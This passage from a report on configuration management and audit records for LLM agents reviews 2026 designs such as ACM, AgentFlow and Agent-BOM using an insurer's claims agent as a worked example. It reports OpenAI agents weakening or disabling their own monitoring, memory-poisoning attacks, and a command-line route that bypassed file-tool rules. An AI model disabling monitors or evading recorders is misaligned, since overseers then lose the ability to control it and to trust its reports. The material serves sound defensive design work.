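When an agent proposes or installs a change, the record should identify the run, the agent's full configuration, and the user or parent agent whose instructions it was following. The model's name is not enough, because the same model might behave differently with another prompt or set of tools. These details have to come from the scaffolding's logs, because an agent's own account may be false. Approval should remain with a person, or with a rule that a named person has approved.

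OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. It may have been what the company calls "benign" over-persistence, or the models may have a tendency to evade monitoring. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare the models on paired tests, rerun them from the same point in a task and examine their internal activity. The answer affects how far anyone should trust these models with other work, but the change needed approval either way.

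Zorz reports that OpenAI has given its automated reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a case that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload, and to shut down any workload that falls short. The reviewer was already supposed to stop agents from getting around security measures, so more detailed instructions may not be enough. It would be safer to keep the monitor's settings where agents can't write to them and have the platform attach a monitor to everything an agent launches, so that an agent that misreads its instructions still can't disable or avoid monitoring.

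An operator could reasonably let a claims agent make small changes to its own settings within fixed limits, such as raising its reasoning effort for a difficult claim or waiting longer before repeating a failed call. The agent should not be able to change its payment limit, its logging or the rules that determine which claims go to staff, even if it has a good reason in a particular case.

### Revising the first and third premises

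The first premise was that people can name and version everything that shapes the system's behaviour. For an agent with memory, sub-agents and outside services, this is false if it means drawing up a complete list before release. A weaker version can be true:

*For each run, the operator can identify every fixed part it controls and save the exact contents of every part that changes in use. For outside parts, it can record the supplier, the name requested, the time and what the service returned.*

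The third premise was that nothing changes without authorised approval. It needs to allow for changes that are too frequent for individual review:

*Every change to a part the operator controls either has authorised approval or stays within limits that someone with authority approved in advance, and the agent cannot alter those limits.*

This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that a note in an agent's memory takes effect immediately, before any testing. The operator therefore has to rely on narrower limits and on testing afterwards.

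The table applies both premises to the claims agent, and assumes that the insurer has since allowed it to write skills and start sub-agents.

| Part | What someone approves in advance | What the system saves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tools | Each description and its digest; the tolerance for weekly tests | The description received, the time and the result of each call |
| Rented model | The snapshot and the tests for its successor | The name requested, the time and any fingerprint returned |
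| Memory | Initial contents, permitted kinds of note and expiry dates | Every change, with its source, and the notes used in each claim |
| Skills | Each new or revised skill, or the tests for minor revisions | The version loaded in each claim |
| Sub-agents | Templates with fixed tools, permissions and monitoring | Serial number, parent, template and full instructions |
| Agent's own settings | The permitted range of each setting | The value used in each claim and what set it |

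Changes by suppliers remain outside the revised third premise, unless a contract gives the insurer the right to approve them.

Approving limits also means that nobody may have approved the particular state that produced a decision. Suppose the memory log shows that on 3 September, after a claim for a burst pipe, the agent wrote a note advising that kitchen leaks are usually sudden. The investigator of the £8,400 payment would find that a manager had approved the rules for memory, but nobody had approved that note. The log would still show whether the note broke those rules, which claim it came from and which later claims used it, so the insurer could check those claims for other wrong payments.

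## Configuration models proposed for agents

Under the revised premises, the insurer would keep separate logs for its outside tools, memory, skills and sub-agents. To explain a single payment, an investigator would have to link these logs to one another and to the approved configuration. Researchers proposed several designs for such linked records in 2026. The closest to classical configuration management is *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, which Audrey Quessadda-Vial published in August.

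### Items, revisions and baselines in ACM

Quessadda-Vial divides an agent system into typed items, such as agents, prompts, models, tools, skills, workflows and policies. Each item has a permanent identifier, and each version of an item, called a revision, has its own identifier and a digest of its contents. Nobody can edit a revision, so changing one word of a prompt creates a new revision and keeps the old one.

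A release baseline in ACM is a fixed list of exact revisions. It does the same job as the insurer's manifest, but it also preserves the links between items and the information needed to assess the release. Each revision has five kinds of status:

| Status | Possible values | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated, archived | An explicit decision; it can only move forward |
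| Quality | Undefined, valid, warning, invalid | Checks on the revision itself |
| Assurance | Unassessed, partial, satisfied | How much of the required evidence exists |
| Impact | None, local, propagated | Changes to this item or to items it depends on |
| Eligibility | Blocked, restricted, eligible | The other four |

Separating quality from assurance prevents people from confusing a missing test with a failed one. If the insurer ran every required test on a new prompt and the prompt failed, the prompt's assurance would be satisfied but its quality would be invalid.

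ACM stores this information in four linked graphs, which are networks of entries joined by typed links:

- The configuration graph contains the revisions that make up the system and shows which depend on which.
- The evolution graph shows which revisions and baselines replaced earlier ones.
- The assurance graph connects revisions to policies, test evidence and evaluations.
- The runtime graph contains what happened in each run, and connects it to the revisions involved.

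A running agent can add to the runtime graph but cannot alter an approved revision. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent appears in the runtime graph with a link to the revision it came from. A program can rebuild the runtime graph by starting from the baseline and applying the logged events in order. Rebuilding gives the same result every time because it does not run the model again, which might produce different output. The rebuilt graph can include only events that were logged.

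### How ACM traces the effects of a change

ACM automates part of a change board's impact analysis by following the links in the configuration graph. Each type of link has one of four policies. "Blocking" and "warning" links pass an impact on to the dependent item, and a blocking link may also restrict that item's use until someone reassesses it. "Informational" links record a dependency without passing on an impact, and the "none" policy turns propagation off.

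Let *I*ₖ(*v*) be the impact on item *v* after *k* rounds, with the values ranked none, local, propagated. In each round, the program calculates:

*I*ₖ₊₁(*v*) = the highest of *I*₀(*v*) and τ(*I*ₖ(*u*)), over every item *u* that *v* depends on

Here τ is the rule for passing an impact along the link from *u* to *v*. ACM lets each operator choose the rule. A simple rule changes "local" to "propagated" and leaves "propagated" and "none" unchanged.

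Suppose the insurer keeps its text about exclusions in one file, which the prompts of its home and motor claims agents both include, and all the links are blocking. Someone on the home team then edits the file.

| Item | Depends on | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions text | Nothing | Local | Local | Local | Local |
| Home prompt | Exclusions text | None | Propagated | Propagated | Propagated |
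| Motor prompt | Exclusions text | None | Propagated | Propagated | Propagated |
| Home agent | Home prompt, payment tool | None | None | Propagated | Propagated |
| Motor agent | Motor prompt, payment tool | None | None | Propagated | Propagated |
| Payment tool | Nothing | None | None | None | None |

The third round changes nothing, so the program has reached a fixed point and stops. A search limited to one level away would have found the two prompts but missed both agents.

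The calculation always ends, even if two agents depend on each other, because an item's impact can never fall and can rise at most twice. Quessadda-Vial also proves that the order in which the program processes the items doesn't affect the answer. The proof requires that a link never creates an impact from nothing and never passes on less when it receives more.

The result is a list of items to recheck, which doesn't show whether the change harmed any of them. For a single agent the list may be obvious, because the prompt, tool descriptions and memory notes all go into the same model input, so a change to any of them affects the whole agent. Propagation is more useful for parts that several agents share, like the exclusions text.

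ACM also depends on the links that people record. Rewording a tool's description can change how a model interprets its prompt, but a graph of the usual dependencies would have no link from the tool to the prompt. ACM also applies the same policy to every link of the same type, so it would treat an agent's link to a payment tool like its link to a calculator unless somebody defined a separate type.

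### What the ACM evaluation tested

Quessadda-Vial wrote a working version of ACM in Python, with adapters that read agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. She ran 27 scenarios on all three frameworks, including a missing reference, an attempt to change a released baseline and a dynamically created agent that sought extra permissions.

The program passed 24 scenarios as planned and 3 with deviations that she describes as deliberate design choices. In all three, a running system had changed since its release. One had an authorised change, one had an undeclared change, and one had a prompt that had drifted from its approved version. In each case, part of the classification came from outside the program's main engine. These cases matter most for agents that change in use, so they deserve further testing.

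The same person designed the model, the program and the scenarios. The results therefore show that the program does what she intended, but not that the model suits real operators. Two of the scenarios did expose inconsistencies between the specification and the program, which led her to refine the rules.

The adapters could not recover everything. CrewAI determines part of an agent's structure only when the agent runs, so its adapter had to supply that part separately. For all three frameworks, the adapters recorded that a branch existed but not the full meaning of its condition. In the insurer's case, the record would show that some claims go to staff, but not the rule for choosing them.

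A second set of tests measured how changes propagate through a configuration of 11 items. In each of nine cases, the change affected either two or five items, and five repetitions gave identical results. Knowing which items were affected reduced the number of elements to inspect by 62 to 85 per cent, but the tests did not measure the time people spent.

In another configuration, which had 13 items and 18 links, a one-level search found six of the nine affected items and full propagation found all nine. Quessadda-Vial built this configuration to contain indirect dependencies, so a one-level search was bound to miss some. Any program that followed the links to the end would have found the same nine. This is a good reason to record dependencies and follow them all the way, but it doesn't show that an operator needs ACM's more elaborate rules.

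ACM does not yet cover long-term memory, continual learning, self-modifying execution strategies, planning among agents, distributed execution, or native protocols such as MCP. Several of these are parts of an agent that change after approval. The insurer could represent an MCP server as an ordinary item and log each memory note as a runtime event, but ACM has no rules for which notes need approval or when they should expire. Quessadda-Vial proposes that future versions distinguish the approved configuration from controlled changes in what an agent knows. ACM also has not been validated at large scale in industry.

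### Records made before an agent runs

Other designs begin at different stages of an agent's life. Alsegier's Agency Configuration Schema begins earliest, at the design stage. As Quessadda-Vial describes it, the schema sets out how variants of an agent may differ in their models, prompts, tools and authority, and a program checks each variant against stated constraints. The insurer could use such a schema to let its home and motor agents have different payment limits while requiring both to keep logs.

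*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) focuses on the files that give coding agents their instructions. In its sample of 10,008 public code repositories, 10.1 per cent of these files were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories. About 58 per cent had only one saved version. Fewer than 1 per cent included a declaration of the agent's permissions, although the program that searched for these declarations was unreliable. If a widely copied file contained a mistake, the file's author would have no list of the projects that needed the correction.

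Madatha's system gives every agent definition a digest and keeps the approved digests in a lockfile, which the installer checks. Each entry in its audit log includes a digest of the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the digests no longer match. The system enforced its rules when Madatha deliberately broke them, but its effect on developers' work is untested. It also relies on the agent to report which code and tests correspond to each requirement.

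All of these controls are ordinary code, because in Madatha's view one unpredictable component can't be trusted to control another. This rule is sensible for checking digests and permissions, but it works less well for the claims agent's memory, because the insurer would need a model or a person to judge which notes give general advice.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a record for reviewers to read before an agent is deployed. It lists the agent's level of autonomy, tool permissions, credentials, memory, approval steps and logging. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools.

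A program then compares the records of successive versions. Dutta and Moharir made 33 random changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or disabling a log, and the program classified all of them correctly. This was a fairly easy test, because the program was comparing structured fields. Changes to the agent that nobody records are a harder problem. If an engineer raised the claims agent's payment limit without updating the record, the comparison would not detect it.

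### Recovering an agent's parts from its code

A record generated from source code depends less on people remembering to update it. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads an agent's code and finds its models, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, as well as the links between them, such as which agent can call which tool. An ordinary bill of materials might show that a system contains a payment tool and two agents without showing which agent can make payments.

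The researchers compared AgentFlow with three bill-of-materials tools on 100 projects, 20 from each of five frameworks.

| Tool | Projects analysed | Components found | Relationships found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera AI-BOM | 100 | 3,615 | None |
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Drako Agent BOM | 100 | 971 | 107 |
| Cisco AI BOM | 100 | 141 | 22 |

Trusera found the most components, but they were mostly models, software packages and related entries, with no agents or prompts. The figure for Drako is unclear because Wang and colleagues count 107 relationships but also write that the tool provides no explicit links between an agent and its parts.

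The researchers compared their own tool with others, using categories that suit its design. The totals also measure quantity rather than accuracy, so a tool that reported false links would score higher. Even so, the other tools evidently left out most of the information an investigator would need about what each agent could use.

AgentFlow typically takes about 14 seconds per project, so an operator could run it at every release and compare the result with the declared permissions. It supports only Python programs on five frameworks and is less effective on unusually structured agents. Because it analyzes code, it can list the actions an agent could take but not the ones it took.

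### Records made during a run

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-layer record called Agent-BOM for investigating attacks. One layer holds the parts that exist before a run, including models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other holds the run's inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Links between the layers show, for instance, which memory entries became part of the context for a decision.

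An investigator can use the graph to ask where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted in memory or spread to other agents, why the agent acted on it, and what harm resulted. The search starts at a suspicious entry, traces its sources backwards and its effects forwards, then checks details such as permissions and confirmations.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM in OpenClaw, a program for running agents, on four composite attacks that covered ten types of risk. One attack poisoned an agent's memory in one session and misused a tool in another. The researchers report that the graph reconstructed the attacks accurately. Agent-BOM therefore covers memory, which ACM leaves out. The agent's recorded reasoning is likely to be the weakest evidence in Agent-BOM, because a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision.

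The skill record that Xia and colleagues propose is narrower. For each run, it lists the skill versions that the system offered, selected, activated or excluded, along with related permission decisions. A system could write this list during the run or assemble it later from logs that share identifiers. Existing systems provide parts of the record, but the complete version is still a proposal. Xia and colleagues warn that it would show association rather than cause, and that an incomplete record could give false assurance.

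| Design | When it makes the record | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsegier's schema | During design | Permitted differences between variants | What a particular run did |
| AgentFlow | From the source code | Links between agents, tools and memory | Which links a run used |
| Madatha's lockfile and log | At installation and during development | Approved digests and a protected history | Work the agent does not report |
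| AgentRiskBOM | Before each deployment | Changes in declared authority | Changes nobody declares |
| ACM | At release, with events added later | Baselines, approvals and dependencies | Rules for memory and self-modification |
| Agent-BOM | During a run | The path from an input to an action | Formal approval of baselines |
| Xia and colleagues' skill record | During or after a run | Skill versions involved | Proof that a skill caused the result |

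No single design covers the whole claims case, so the insurer needs both a baseline to identify what people approved and a run record to show what the agent used.

### A minimal run record for the claims agent

The insurer doesn't need four graphs to investigate one agent. It needs a short record for each claim, with references to the manifest, the change records and a restricted store that holds the full text. Suppose it had introduced these, along with the memory log and the rules for memory, before September. The record for the £8,400 payment might look like this:

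| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Claim and payment references; 14 September 2026, 10:42; identifier of the server start |
| Approved configuration | Digest of manifest 41, which lists prompt 14, release 3.2 and the model settings |
| Model | "Alder-2026-05-12"; time of each call; system fingerprint, if returned |
| Input | Digest of the exact text sent in each call |
| Outside tools | Digest of each description; time of each call; digest of each result |
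| Memory | Digest of the contents at the start; notes placed in the input: number 212 |
| Skills and sub-agents | None |
| Deviations in force | None |
| Human review | None |
| Decision | Pay £8,400 |
| Previous record | Digest of the record before this one |

The scaffolding writes the record, and the agent has no permission to change it. The last field uses Madatha's chain of digests, which would reveal later changes if the insurer kept a copy of the latest digest elsewhere.

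### Answering the investigator

On 2 November the investigator uses the payment reference to find the record. The manifest's digest leads to prompt 14 and release 3.2. The server's loading log contains the same digest, and later checks that day found no change. The record shows that the insurer requested the approved model snapshot, but it can't show which weights or serving software produced the answers.

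According to the change records, the claims manager and an engineer approved prompt 14, and the board approved the model snapshot and the use of the damage estimator. The claims manager had approved the rules for memory.

This answers the questions that traceability covers, except for the parts that outside firms run. To find out why the agent paid, the investigator reads the saved text. The policy lookup tool had returned the exclusion for slow leaks, so the agent had the correct wording. The damage estimator had reported the cause as uncertain. The insurer's functional baseline requires the agent to pass doubtful claims to a person, so the agent should have passed this one on.

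The input also contained memory note 212, the agent's advice of 3 September that kitchen leaks are usually sudden.

To test this likely cause, an engineer submits the saved September input 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. The agent pays the claim 21 times with the note and twice without it. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The provider may have changed its serving software since September, but both sets of tests ran on the same software, so such a change could not by itself explain the difference.

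The note therefore probably caused the payment, although the agent sometimes pays this claim without it. Those two payments are a separate problem, which the insurer should fix with a clearer prompt. The investigator can also conclude the following:

- The fixed parts that the insurer controls matched an approved configuration.
- Nobody had approved note 212, and it broke the approved rules because it gave general advice. The filter for notes had failed to catch it.
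- The version of the damage estimator is still unknown, but its saved report is enough to show what it told the agent.

The revised third premise was false for this payment because a part the insurer controls had changed outside its approved limits. The insurer could see this from the records and could also search them for every other run whose input included note 212. If the search found 140 claims, staff could recheck those instead of the roughly 12,000 the agent had handled since 3 September.

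### Storage, privacy and confidentiality

Storage would cost the insurer very little. If each claim produces 200 kilobytes of text, counting repeated passages once, 200 claims a day would add up to about 15 gigabytes a year. The customers' photographs take up much more space, but an insurer would normally keep those anyway. A company with a million runs a day would need about 73 terabytes a year for the text alone, and might save the full text of only its riskier runs.

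Privacy is a more serious problem. The saved inputs contain names, addresses and descriptions of people's homes, and the insurer would be keeping another copy. It could delete the text after a fixed period and keep the short record, but then nobody could repeat an experiment like the one on note 212. The insurer discovered the wrong payment within seven weeks, so keeping the text for a year would have been enough here, but some errors take longer to emerge.

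Replacing personal details with digests offers less protection than it seems to. If policy numbers have eight digits, anyone can compute the digests of all 100 million and look for a match. Mixing a key into each digest prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. The chain should also contain only digests, so that the insurer can delete a customer's text without breaking the chain.

Dutta and Moharir expect that a record requiring suppliers to fully disclose private prompts or raw credentials would fail in practice. Their format accepts a digest in place of a prompt and lets the record's author mark a field as unknown. A customer could tell from the digest that a supplier's prompt had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. An auditor would need access to the prompt itself after an incident to judge that.

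Detailed records can leak secrets too. In Madatha's study, 3.18 per cent of the agent files contained text that matched the pattern of a credential, such as a password or access key. If an operator copied such files into every run record, credentials could be stolen from more places. The operator should scan the files for credentials before copying them and restrict who can read the full text.

### Failures from real deployments that remain untested

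Researchers evaluated these designs by examining the code or documentation of real agents, running prepared scenarios, deliberately breaking rules or staging attacks. None reconstructed the published incidents at Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is unclear how much the designs would have helped there.

A customer could not have detected Anthropic's 2025 routing error from its run records. A provider could use a runtime graph to link each answer to the server group that produced it, but ACM's propagation tests used configurations of 11 and 13 items, far smaller than that of a service running on three hardware platforms.

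The Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning raises a different problem, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A dependency graph could have shown that the agent needed testing after the change, but not that the tests should include an hour's wait. A run record would have helped only if it included the idle time, and the engineers had no particular reason to record that until they understood the bug.

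In October 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. AgentRiskBOM can detect a disabled log when the change appears in the declared configuration, but these agents changed running software. ACM's scenario for undeclared changes is closer to this case, although it did not test an agent that could interfere with the recording. An agent may also act through a route that the recorder doesn't cover. Xia and colleagues applied their design to two existing agent systems, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, and found a command-line route that the rules for file tools did not cover. A recorder attached only to the file tools would miss changes made that way.

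Memory has been tested to some extent, but Li and colleagues studied attacks, in which there is a malicious entry to find. Note 212 did not come from an attack. An agent might also write hundreds of reasonable notes over several months that together make it too generous. Removing one note at a time would then show little effect, so the investigator would have to compare whole copies of the memory from different dates.
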